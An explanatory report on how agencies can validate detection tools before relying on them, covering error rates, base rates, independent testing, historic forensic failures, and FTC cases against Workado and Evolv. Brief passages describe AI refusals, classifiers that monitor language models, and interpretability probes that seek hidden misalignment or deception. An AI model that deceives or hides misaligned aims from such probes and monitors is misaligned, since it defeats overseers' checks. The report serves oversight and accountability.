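# Testing AI safety and detection tools before public agencies rely on them

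## What agencies buy and what it means to validate it

Police forces, courts, schools and government departments buy software to detect things like chatbot-written essays, faked passport photos, gunshots and dangerous requests to AI assistants. The software produces a score or an alert, and an official acts on it. Validating such a tool means showing through tests that it performs well enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Both matter because a detector that works well for one agency can be unsuitable for another that sees different material or attaches harsher consequences to a flag.

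Buyers have not always asked for such evidence. For *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (2023), Autio, Cummings and colleagues interviewed 11 US state and federal officials in early 2022 and presented their draft to 25 more in workshops. They concluded that procurement processes "rarely take performance and evaluation into account". The sample is small, and they offer their findings as a starting point for discussion. But most of the officials they interviewed already knew technology well, so an ordinary purchasing office is unlikely to do better.

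### Four kinds of product

Detectors of AI-made content estimate whether a text, image, recording or video was made or altered with a generative model. The US State Department is buying such a detector for passport and visa applications. The trade publication Biometric Update reports in *Paravision confirms passport photo, deepfake detection role in State Department contract* that Paravision's software will check applicants' photos and identify manipulated or AI-generated ones. The department has to decide whether to accept each photo as a true picture of the applicant.

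Sensor and biometric detectors use physical signals to detect gunfire, scan visitors for weapons, or compare faces. The US Social Security Administration, which must decide whether people are who they claim to be, has signed an agreement worth up to $29.6 million that includes biometric verification. According to Biometric Update's *US Social Security awards Carahsoft identity, biometrics deal worth up to $29.6M*, the public award data do not name the technology or even the type of biometric. Without that information, outsiders cannot begin to assess whether it works.

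Safety classifiers are models that label the inputs or outputs of a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) as safe or unsafe. In 2025, the Pentagon contracted with the AI company Anthropic for a version of Claude on classified networks. According to the blogger thezvi, who relies partly on private sources in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, that version came with monitoring classifiers that could refuse a request outright or flag it for later analysis. The classifiers therefore affect whether a staff member's request goes through. Wrong refusals matter to such a buyer. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported after a freedom-of-information lawsuit that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That phrase covers more than classifiers, because a language model can also refuse on its own.

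Interpretability tools assess a model by its internal workings instead of its answers. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to detect a property such as deception. The clearest public-sector user is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. An AISI job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes using probes and related methods to find misalignment (aims at odds with the developer's) that a model's visible behaviour does not reveal. The role may also involve independently analysing developers' claims before decisions to deploy a model.

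AISI uses and researches these tools, but nothing shows that it buys them. The market is young. Goodfire, an interpretability company, names the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners, none of them a government agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal procurement give priority to interpretable AI, but this is not current practice. An agency offered a "lie detector for AI" should keep in mind that AISI still lists as an open research question whether several detectors together would catch lies better than a single probe.

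### Checking the specification and checking the use

A tool can meet every requirement in its specification and still be useless for the job, so engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification compares the software with what the buyer ordered, and validation compares it with what the buyer needs. NASA's *IV&V Overview* puts these as two questions: "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" The current standard from IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, covers both conformity to requirements and whether a product "satisfies its intended use and user needs".

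Suppose a passport office orders a detector that must return a score within two seconds and recognise images from five named generators. A tester can verify both requirements in an afternoon. But applicants may use a sixth generator, or print a fake and photograph the print. The detector could miss these images and still meet its specification. Testers can't find this fault through verification alone, because the fault is in the specification itself.

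The opposite failure also occurs, when faulty code implements a sound method. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the presidential science advisers on PCAST, covers programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. It treats the scientific validity of the method and the correctness of the software that implements it as separate questions, and a buyer needs an answer to both.

Vendors may also offer an explanation, such as highlighting suspicious sentences or placing a heat map over a face. This does not validate the tool, because a plausible account of one flag does not show how often the flags are right. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) classify systems by whether they are valid and whether they are explainable. The troublesome category is systems that people can follow but nobody has shown to be reliable, because people may trust them even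 when their outputs are wrong. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel do not want validation to become an excuse for secrecy, and a person facing an accusation has good reason to want an explanation.

### Valid in principle and valid in this agency's hands

PCAST named two levels of validation. *Foundational validity* means that empirical studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended application. It establishes that the method can work. *Validity as applied* means that the people using the method have applied it reliably in practice.

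A method has foundational validity only within a certain range of conditions. PCAST accepted some of the DNA programs for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the intact DNA, and asked for substantially more evidence outside that range. A text detector's validity might similarly be limited to unedited English essays of more than 500 words from four named models. If a vendor cannot state such limits, the studies behind the product probably did not test for them.

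PCAST described the second level with human examiners in mind. It wanted proof that the examiner could apply the method, a record of what the examiner did, and test samples relevant to the case at hand. With software, the examiner's place is taken by the agency's whole set-up, made up of its cameras, its settings, the staff who read the alerts, and the people whose documents or faces it processes. Error rates from clean, complete fingerprints do not apply to smudged fragments, nor do those from studio portraits apply to phone pictures taken in a kitchen. This gap between test data and real data is called distribution shift.

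No outside body can complete the second level of validation for the agency. The business magazine Raconteur makes this point about AISI, whose testing of leading models might reassure some purchasers. Whoever deploys a service remains responsible for how it behaves.

### What the error rates mean

Every rate in this field depends on ground truth, the correct answer for each test item. Somebody has to establish those answers without using the tool under test, and ordinary casework does not supply them. PCAST reports that a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the bureau had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. He assumed that every mistake had come to light. A school makes the same assumption when it treats having "never had a complaint" about its AI-text detector as evidence that the detector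 is accurate.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the tool flags an item. Once the threshold is fixed, two rates describe the tool's performance. The detection rate, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of items it should flag that it does flag. The false positive rate is the share of harmless or genuine items that it wrongly flags. Buyers should check which outcome a vendor counts as "positive". In PCAST's fingerprint examples, it is a match, which points towards guilt. In an identity check, a match clears the applicant, and a failure to match raises the flag.

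Neither rate gives the chance that a particular flag is correct. That chance is the precision, the share of the tool's flags that are correct. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the items the tool will check, regardless of which tool is used. For example, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% could be run on two sets of 10,000 documents, one in which 2% are AI-written and one in which 20% are.

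| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written documents | 200 | 2,000 |
| Correctly flagged (90% of these) | 180 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written documents | 9,800 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (1% of these) | 98 | 80 |
| Correctly passed | 9,702 | 7,920 |
| All flags | 278 | 1,880 |
| Precision | 65% | 96% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 35% | 4% |

In the first column, the tool's false positive rate is 1%, but a teacher who treats every flag as proof will be wrong about one time in three. The 98 false flags are 1% of the human-written documents but 35% of all flags. In the second column, the same software's flags are far more trustworthy because a larger share of the documents is AI-written.

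The calculation fits on one line:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

For the first column, precision is 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 0.65. With these two rates, precision falls to one half when about 1.1% of documents are AI-written, and below that point most flags are wrong. The same problem affects tools that look for anything rare, such as weapons at a school entrance. An agency rarely knows its base rate in advance, but it can run the formula with low, medium and high guesses and check whether the planned use is acceptable at each one.

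A higher base rate makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the number of honest writers wrongly flagged falls only from 98 to 80 between the columns.

A stricter threshold reduces false flags but misses more AI-written documents. Suppose it lowers the detection rate to 70% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. Among 10,000 documents, 2% of them AI-written, the tool now raises 140 correct flags and 49 false ones. Precision rises to 74%, but the tool misses 60 AI-written documents instead of 20. Which setting is better depends on what the agency does with a flag. The looser setting may be fine if a flag leads to a short conversation, but even 74% precision is poor if it leads to an expulsion hearing. All of these rates are also estimates, and a small test makes them imprecise.

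### What "independent" requires

Validation is independent when the people who design, run and report it gain nothing from the tool's success and the vendor cannot overrule them. Software engineers worked out the details long ago for systems such as submarines and the Space Shuttle. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes their approach, which divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. For a purchaser, this means asking who pays for the validation, who chooses the data and who can stop publication.

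Whoever controls a test's budget can end the test or underfund it. The National Academies committee judged one NASA safety office managerially independent, because it reported to its centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but financially dependent, because part of its funding came from that programme. Vendor funding can still be acceptable. In clinical trials, as PCAST notes, the drug company pays and independent researchers conduct the study. The payer must have no hold over the work once it has begun. Disclosing the funding also helps readers judge the work. Autio and colleagues state on their second page that Google Cloud supported their paper with a grant. Readers may want to consider this when weighing the paper's recommendations to "accelerate" government purchases of AI, but it is less reason to doubt the finding that agencies rarely evaluate what they buy.

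The choice of test data probably determines more results than money does. A vendor who picks the fakes can pick ones its product already recognises. Under the engineers' definition, the testing team alone decides what to examine and how, and it uses its own tools where it can, since shared tools can hide shared errors. For a detector, the team should also control the ground truth, because if the vendor supplied the labels, the test partly measures how well the product agrees with the vendor's own judgements.

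The National Academies committee wanted findings reported to the developer and the customer's management at the same time, so that neither could soften them first. PCAST went further, wanting data, software and results open to other scientists.

Independence comes in degrees, and more of it can delay findings. The US Navy had one of its laboratories write software for Trident submarines and a separate one check it. At the least independent end, a developer's own staff check their colleagues' work and report to the same managers, which the committee thought could "only barely" count as independent. But the Air Force told the committee that the further the checkers were from the developers, the later their findings arrived. The agency's own project team can also be too close, since it has a purchase to defend. NASA headquarters described the checker as an organisation that is "neither the developer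 nor the acquirer".

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) comes fairly close to this standard with its Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests of commercial identity-checking products. The department runs the tests, assembles the attacks and publishes the results, as Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* describes. But it leaves out the vendors' names, so a buyer has to get a particular product's score from the vendor.

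Paravision cites this rally among its independent evaluations, along with face-recognition tests by the US standards institute NIST and laboratory tests of whether a live person is in front of the camera. The 2025 rally tested matching selfies to documents, detecting forged documents and the same live-person check. DHS is only now adding a dedicated deepfake category and will accept entries from December 2026, about ten weeks after the State Department signed its contract. The outside tests may therefore be independent but cover only related tasks. In April the department had also bought $24,717 worth of Paravision software licences. Biometric Update's *US State Department awards Paravision up to $6.5M for digital identity assurance* reports that public records do not establish whether that was a trial. If it was a trial and used real application photos with known answers, its results would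 be better evidence for this purchase than anything on the vendor's list.

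## Forensic and security tools adopted before they were tested

Agencies relied on untested detectors long before detectors used machine learning. The six described here include laboratory methods, a lie detector, a training programme for airport officers and a fraud. All came into wide use before anyone independent had shown they worked well enough for the job.

### Comparative bullet-lead analysis

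FBI examiners compared the chemical makeup of bullets when police had no gun to test, or when a bullet was too mangled to show the marks of a barrel. They measured seven elements, including arsenic and antimony, in the crime-scene bullet and in cartridges linked to the suspect. If the amounts were close enough, they testified that the bullets probably came from the same source. Some examiners made much stronger claims. The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) quotes one who, citing 21 years' experience, told a Texas court, "I can determine if bullets came from the same box of ammunition".

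Investigators had used comparative bullet lead analysis since the 1960s. The FBI laboratory applied it in about 2,500 cases from the early 1980s to 2004, and prosecutors introduced the results at trial in fewer than 20 percent of them, according to an FBI press release (2007). Shooter and Cooper's *A Template for Enhancing the Impact of the National Academy of Sciences* refers to more than 2,500 convictions, but the FBI's figure counts cases examined.

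In 2002, after a former FBI metallurgist published criticisms, the FBI asked the Council for an outside review. The committee approved of the chemistry and called the FBI's instruments the best available, but it was unclear what a match meant. One uniform volume of lead could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, and a single box could hold bullets of 14 different compositions. Nobody knew how often separate volumes matched by coincidence or how ammunition was distributed around the country, so a jury could not tell whether many other people in the defendant's town owned matching bullets.

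The FBI claimed that its comparison procedure would produce a false match once in 2,500 times. But the National Research Council concluded that neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate was available for the method as the FBI applied it. The committee also came to believe that examiners had replaced the laboratory's written statistical procedure with an unwritten one. Buyers of modern detectors can also find that an accurate measurement doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a microphone may record a bang perfectly without establishing that it was a gunshot.

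The FBI suspended the bullet lead test when the report appeared and ended it in September 2005, while maintaining that the test's scientific foundation was sound. It wrote to about 300 laboratories and other agencies. It agreed to review its examiners' testimony only in late 2007, after *The Washington Post*, CBS News and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, brought specific cases to its attention. *Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies* (LeBeau, 2013) reports that the reviewers judged the testimony inappropriate in 150 of 232 transcripts. In those 150, the examiner had tied a bullet to one box, overstated a match in some other way, or failed to mention how many unrelated bullets would also match.

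Overstated testimony does not prove that a defendant was innocent, and courts have disagreed about whether to overturn convictions in such cases. The Innocence Project's *Three Freed, and FBI Continues to Review Ballistic Cases* (2010) reported at least three overturned convictions. Other courts let convictions stand because the jury had heard about the method's limits or because there was enough other evidence.

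### Bite marks

Dentists who testify about bite marks compare an injury on a victim's skin with a suspect's teeth. Dental records are a sound way to identify the dead, but Giannelli (2017), in *Forensic Science*, explains why courts were wrong to assume that the same reasoning applies to bite marks. A bite usually records only the edges of six to eight front teeth, shows no fillings or crowns, and is left on skin that stretches. A Texas burglary case in 1954 depended on a bite in a piece of cheese, and two decades later a prosecution expert in the same state matched a defendant's teeth to a mark on a murder victim. Hundreds of trials with bite mark testimony followed, and as of 2017 Giannelli knew of no reported American decision that had rejected it.

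In 1960 a British dentist had several people bite into food, and concluded from the results that courts should never admit identifications based on bite bruises in flesh. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology did not publish a full review until 2022, when Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues considered more than 400 sources in *Bitemark Analysis*. The method rests on three premises: that people's front teeth are unique, that skin records the differences accurately, and that an examiner can read them. The review found that the data supported none of these. Examiners could disagree over whether an injury was a bite at all, and two bites by the same person on the same victim could look different. Experiments on cadavers probably make the method look more reliable than it is in practice, because real attacks happen under less controlled conditions.

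The dentists' professional board also no longer allows examiners to declare a match. Under its 2018 guidelines, they can report only that a suspect is excluded, that a suspect is not excluded, or that the result is inconclusive. In 2009, the National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* suggested that the method might reliably rule suspects out, but Sauerwein and colleagues found no support even for that.

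Because of the delay, some defendants spent most of their adult lives in prison. Police in Oregon arrested Robert Wallace Lyons for murder in 1989 based on bite-mark analysis, and he was released in July 2026, aged 61 (Wilson, 2026, *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science*). In *Jimmie ‘Chris’ Duncan Is Released After 27 Years on Louisiana’s Death Row*, the Innocence Project, a campaigning group, attributes at least 39 wrongful convictions and indictments to bite marks, though they were not always the only evidence. According to ProPublica, Duncan's jury also heard from a jailhouse informant, and the state was still appealing when he left prison.

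### Microscopic hair comparison

Hair examiners claimed they could link a hair from a crime scene to a particular person by comparing it with that person's hair under a microscope. The FBI laboratory made these comparisons for decades and trained state examiners to make them. A hair without its root holds too little nuclear DNA for ordinary testing, so no laboratory could check the examiners' answers until 1996, when forensic laboratories began to use mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers.

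In 2002 FBI scientists used mitochondrial DNA to recheck hairs from the bureau's past cases. In 9 of 80 cases where examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable, DNA showed that they came from different people, a result PCAST later highlighted. At least 11 percent of the matches were therefore wrong, though this is not a false positive rate. Relatives in the same maternal line share mitochondrial DNA, so some of the other 71 pairs may also have come from different people.

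The FBI did not begin a wide review of past testimony for another decade. According to NACDL, the association of American criminal defence lawyers, it agreed to one after courts had exonerated three men whom three different FBI examiners had helped to convict. In April 2015 the FBI reported in its first results that examiners had made erroneous statements in 257 of the 268 trials in which their testimony counted against the defendant. At least 35 of those defendants had received death sentences, and nine had already been executed. As with bullet lead, the reviewers assessed what examiners had told juries, and many of these defendants may have been guilty.

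### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from the traces whether the person is lying. American police began using it in the 1920s. Federal agencies later used it to screen applicants and staff for spies, which is much harder than questioning a suspect about a known crime.

Researchers had tested the polygraph many times, but mostly on volunteers in mock crimes and seldom in security screening. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, commissioned a full assessment from the National Research Council. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) concluded that tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection. It found the polygraph too inaccurate to justify relying on it for security screening.

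The report illustrated this with an imagined workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than screening polygraphs probably are. If examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 innocent people also fail, so only about 0.5 percent of those who fail are spies. A threshold that requires stronger evidence to fail someone clears most of the innocent employees, but it also clears most of the spies. Vendors of lie detectors for AI models face the same problem whenever lies are rare.

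US intelligence agencies still use the polygraph. Some defenders say it is useful because it deters people or prompts confessions, but that is a different claim from detecting lies and needs its own evidence. Wrong results harm honest applicants who fail and any agency that trusts a pass. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

### Behaviour detection at US airports

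The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and select some for extra screening. It began expanding this programme, called SPOT, across the country in 2007. In 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that TSA had deployed SPOT nationwide before determining whether it had a valid scientific basis.

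DHS, TSA's parent department, finished a validation study in 2011 and presented it as support for the programme. GAO examined the study in 2013 and found that, because of weaknesses in its design and data, it could not show whether the programme worked. GAO also cited reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people told truth from lies no better than chance or only slightly better. TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme by then. GAO recommended limiting further funding until there was evidence that the programme worked, and DHS disagreed. In 2017, ten years after the expansion began, GAO still found no valid evidence for most of the behavioural signs on TSA's revised list.

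Nobody can count the attackers SPOT deterred, so TSA could always argue that there were some. Attackers are also so rare at airports that routine screening could never have shown what share of them the programme detected. An agency in this position has to test its programme with actors carrying prohibited items before it hires thousands of officers.

### The GT200 "bomb detector"

The GT200, which a British company sold as a long-range detector of explosives and drugs, was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna and no working electronics. The seller claimed the antenna would swing towards the target substance. Thailand's armed forces and police bought hundreds of the devices in the years before 2010. In October 2009, bombs exploded in two southern Thai towns after GT200 operators had checked the vehicles carrying them and found nothing.

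Public pressure led the Thai government to hold a blind test in February 2010. In each trial, testers hid explosive in one of four boxes, and an operator who did not know which box held it tried to find it with the device. Operators succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, while guessing would have produced about 5 successes. The prime minister halted further purchases, but army commanders defended the device and some units kept carrying it. In 2013 a British court convicted the manufacturer, Gary Bolton, of fraud and sentenced him to seven years in prison.

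A blind test with four boxes and a sample of explosive would have shown that the bomb detector did not work before the first one was purchased. Soldiers had sincerely vouched for it, but small movements of the hand can steer a freely swinging antenna without the operator noticing, so it tends to point where the operator already suspects a bomb. The operator therefore must not know which box holds the explosive during the test.

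### What the two national reports found

Congress commissioned the National Academies' 2009 report after deciding that forensic science needed significant improvement. The committee reviewed the main disciplines and found that drug chemistry, toxicology and DNA analysis rested on solid theory and research, while practitioners had developed many other techniques from observation and experience alone. Only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect a sample to one individual with a high degree of certainty. The report also called the courts "utterly ineffective" in dealing with the problem.

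In its 2016 report, PCAST examined whether anyone had measured how often forensic methods that compare features were wrong, using studies with known answers. It found foundational validity for fingerprint comparison and for analysis of DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two. But the false positive rate for fingerprints could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another, far above the 1 in 11 million that an FBI witness had once claimed. PCAST found only one properly designed study of firearms comparison and wanted more. It found that bite mark analysis, hair comparison and the matching of shoeprints to individual shoes lacked foundational validity.

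Both reports called for research into whether forensic methods are valid, and PCAST wanted NIST to evaluate them. Congress began funding this work in 2018. A NIST foundation review assesses what empirical data support a method, and NIST lists five begun so far, on digital evidence, DNA mixtures, bite marks, firearms and footwear. Under *NIST Scientific Foundation Reviews* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2020), outsiders must be able to obtain the evidence, others must be able to check or reproduce it, and other researchers must have scrutinised it. A buyer can apply these criteria to a vendor's validation file, where an unpublished white paper would fail the first because outsiders could not obtain it.

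NIST is not a regulator and cannot stop agencies from using a method. Its reviews also cover whole disciplines, so a favourable review would not validate a particular product.

### What practitioners and prosecutors replied

On the day the bullet-lead report came out, the FBI cited about 50 peer-reviewed articles and the method's record of surviving legal challenges. Neither addressed the committee's criticism, because the committee had already accepted that the FBI could measure trace elements. It did not know how many other bullets would match, and a judge's decision to admit testimony could not establish that number.

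PCAST met stronger resistance. The FBI accused it of making sweeping claims and ignoring published research, the national association of district attorneys said it was usurping the role of the courts, and the Justice Department declined to adopt its recommendations on what courts should admit. The two sides disagreed about what should count as evidence. PCAST counted only studies in which examiners judged many samples with known answers, while practitioners thought training, experience and a wider range of research should count too. PCAST then invited its critics to send in studies it had missed, and said in a January 2017 addendum that the replies had not filled the gaps.

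The practitioners have a stronger case when they say that an imperfect method can still help an investigation. According to the 2009 report, techniques too weak for court might offer leads, and the National Research Council thought that bullet lead analysis could properly add to other evidence in some cases. An agency can therefore limit the actions its staff may take when a tool flags something, but these limits must still apply once a case reaches court. In a New Jersey trial the prosecutor compared bullets to snowflakes and fingerprints. An appeal court found the comparison seriously misleading, but the state's supreme court let the conviction stand, partly because the defence had been free to challenge the expert.

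### Why untested tools stay in use

Courts tend to rely on earlier rulings. Once a few judges had admitted bite marks, others stopped asking for proof that the method was reliable. Giannelli quotes a former federal judge, Nancy Gertner, who explained that a busy trial judge can lean on decades of case law and expect the appeal court to agree. In 1993 the Supreme Court asked judges to check scientific reliability, but even that changed little in criminal cases. Purchasing offices do something similar when they accept a list of other customers as evidence that a tool works, because a longer list is no better evidence if none of those customers tested the tool.

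Practitioners have also judged their own methods. Under the older legal standard, a technique was admissible if the relevant field generally accepted it, and for bite marks that field was the dentists who analysed them. The legal scholar Michael Saks argued that the courts' approval in turn persuaded these dentists, who had doubted their abilities. People can overrate a tool without being dishonest, because they use it every day, remember its successes and have careers invested in it.

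Forensic examiners could not discover their errors from casework, because the correct answers were not known. A hair examiner who declared a match usually saw the defendant convicted, and the conviction seemed to confirm the match, even though the examiner's testimony had helped produce it. Automated tools can create the same loop. If a school punishes the pupils a detector flags and counts the punishments as correct detections, the detector will appear very accurate.

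Because nobody had measured the method's error rate, defence lawyers could not cite one, and examiners could describe their errors as rare without being contradicted. Examiners were best placed to run the studies, but they had little reason to do so while courts kept accepting their testimony. Calls for research on bite marks date back to 1960, and Sauerwein and colleagues write that these have largely been ignored.

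### Why DNA analysis was different

DNA analysis came to forensic work from mainstream biology, where scientists with no stake in convictions already understood the theory. According to the National Academies, researchers rigorously tested and validated it before investigators used it. Outside scientists then examined its early use in court, notably in a New York case in 1989, and two national committees reported on it by 1996. Their work clarified the statistics and made the rules for declaring a match less subjective.

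DNA profiling was also well suited to testing. A laboratory can take samples from known donors and check whether analysts identify them correctly. Population data show how common each genetic marker is, and the developers chose 13 markers so that two people would rarely match on all of them. An analyst can therefore tell a court how rare a profile is, a figure bullet-lead examiners never had. Laboratories still mislabel and contaminate samples, so the overall risk of a false match is higher than the chance of a coincidental match. This early success was also limited to clear samples from one person, and software that interprets complex mixtures needed separate validation.

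DNA testing also provided something close to ground truth for checking the older methods. By 2015 it had led to 329 exonerations in the United States, and more than a quarter of those convictions had involved pattern evidence such as hair, tyre tracks or bite marks, according to a newspaper count that Giannelli cites. Many of these errors would never have come to light without stored biological samples. Few of today's detectors have an equivalent check. No later test can show who wrote a pupil's essay, so a school that wants to know a detector's error rate has to collect essays of known authorship before it starts using the tool.

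## Checking a vendor's accuracy claim

Sales material for a detector usually includes an accuracy figure, such as "98% accurate". Accuracy is the share of all test items that the tool labelled correctly, including both those it flagged and those it left alone. This figure can mislead a buyer even when the vendor calculates it honestly.

Suppose a tester runs two detectors on the same 500 AI-written and 500 human-written essays. The first catches every AI-written essay but also flags 50 of the human-written ones. The second catches 450 of the AI-written essays and flags none of the human-written ones. Both are 95% accurate, but a school that holds a hearing after every flag would much prefer the second. Accuracy also depends on the mix of essays. If only 2% are AI-written, a program that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

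### Questions to ask about the figure

1. What task does the figure describe? Recognising an essay that a chatbot wrote from start to finish is easier than finding two chatbot sentences in a pupil's own work.
2. Whose data did the testers use? The test items should resemble the agency's own, and none should come from the data on which the developer trained the tool.
3. What threshold did the testers set, and what was the base rate in the test? A brochure may combine the detection rate from a sensitive setting with the false positive rate from a strict one.
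4. Which items did the testers leave out? If a tool gives no answer on 200 of 1,000 images and is right about 784 of the other 800, the vendor can advertise 98% accuracy, although the tool gave a correct answer for only 78% of the images.
5. Which version of the software did they test? The vendor may have changed it since, and forgers may have moved on to newer generators.
6. Who ran the test, and who paid for it?

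### Workado's 98 percent

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado had advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human-written from AI-generated text with 98.3% accuracy. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the model behind the product. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online with their test results. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

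The students' model sorted whole texts into two classes, AI-generated or not. Workado's product coloured individual sentences red, orange or green, so an accuracy figure for whole texts does not show how often a red sentence is AI-written. According to one advertisement, the tool would "flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". That might help a marketer who wants livelier prose, but it would be a false positive for a teacher checking whether a student used AI.

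Most of the gap between the advertised figure and the FTC's comes from the data used to train and test the model. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Its accuracy on other academic text was 98.3%, the figure Workado later advertised. The students also tested it on non-academic text, which is closer to what Workado's customers submitted. Its best accuracy there was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts.

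The last of these numbers is a detection rate, the share of AI-generated texts the model caught. The FTC's press release called it an accuracy rate of 53%, and an FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If the non-academic test set was half human and half AI-generated, and the 74.5% and 53.2% figures came from the same test, the model correctly passed about 96% of the human texts, because the average of 53.2% and 95.8% is 74.5%. It would then have missed nearly half the AI-generated texts but wrongly flagged few human ones. The regulator's figure therefore needs the same checks as the vendor's.

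On those assumptions, Workado could have raised its accuracy figure just by changing the mix of human and AI-generated texts. If 2% of a set of marketing texts were AI-generated, the same model would be about 95% accurate, but only about one in five of the texts it flagged would actually be AI-generated.

Although the students' non-academic results were public, Workado left them out of its advertising. Its advertisements also named GPT-4, Claude and Bard, but the students had trained the model only on ChatGPT's output, and Workado did not check how well the model handled the others' output. The students were testing their own model, so the tests that the FTC described as independent were independent only of Workado.

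### What the Workado order does and does not require

The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. According to the FTC's summary, Workado may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more years. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), in the version released for public comment, defines such evidence as objective work by qualified people using methods that their profession accepts.

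The FTC's order against Workado sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require an outside tester. Workado paid nothing and did not have to withdraw the detector, so it can comply by making no accuracy claims. Each later violation could cost it up to $53,088. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing.

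Buyers should not assume that Workado must publish its evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence online, but the FTC did not list this requirement when it announced the final order.

### Evolv and the laboratory report

Evolv Technologies sells Express, a walk-through scanner that uses electromagnetic fields and software to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, outperform metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. More than 800 American schools had installed it.

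Evolv also advertised a favourable outside report. In March 2022 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, published an overall score of 2.84 out of 3. Evolv called the centre a "fully independent third party" and described the results as validation.

A private version of the report was much less favourable. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that the private version gave the scanner 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives. The scanner had missed them in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, or about 10 times. With so few walkthroughs, the true miss rate could be from about 25% to 60%, but even the lowest rate in that range would contradict a claim to detect all weapons.

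The overall score hid this weakness because it was an average. The security trade publication IPVM reported in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* that the criteria gave far more weight to minor features, such as working LED lights, than to finding weapons. A product that scores 3 on nineteen criteria and 1.3 on finding weapons still averages 2.9.

IPVM drew on more than 1,000 pages of documents. A draft agreement named Evolv as the paying sponsor, and emails showed the company drafting the scoring criteria. Evolv then went through at least 14 drafts of the report and, in one, deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". It also sponsored conference luncheons that NCS4 offered at $10,000 each. IPVM is a persistent critic of Evolv, which had refused to let it test the scanner. But the BBC saw some of the same documents, and the FTC later made similar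 allegations.

NCS4 replied that Evolv had only given feedback through tracked changes, and that NCS4 had not edited individual ratings. It added that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", which contradicts Evolv's advertising. Evolv said it had never asked for changes to the scores, although IPVM quotes Evolv's marketing chief asking, the day before publication, whether NCS4 could delete a score.

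Evolv also argued that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would help attackers, and it offered the private report to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. That is a fair reason to keep the details from the public, but an agency considering the scanner needs them and should ask for the private report before it signs a contract.

A similar dispute followed in Britain. Evolv announced that testers including the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government body, had found its scanner highly effective. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, the BBC found that NPSA does not do this kind of testing. Evolv then said that a private company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the scanner using NPSA standards, but Metrix NDT disputed the word "validated". NPSA does publish a method for comparing such scanners, the *Discriminative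 Metal Detection Systems Test Method*. A buyer can ask for results obtained with this method but should read them, because a product can perform badly in a test that follows an official method.

### The FTC's case against Evolv

In October 2022 an Evolv scanner at a school in Utica, New York, missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. A vendor could truthfully advertise few false alarms at the lower setting and better detection at the higher one, even though a school can't get both results at the same time.

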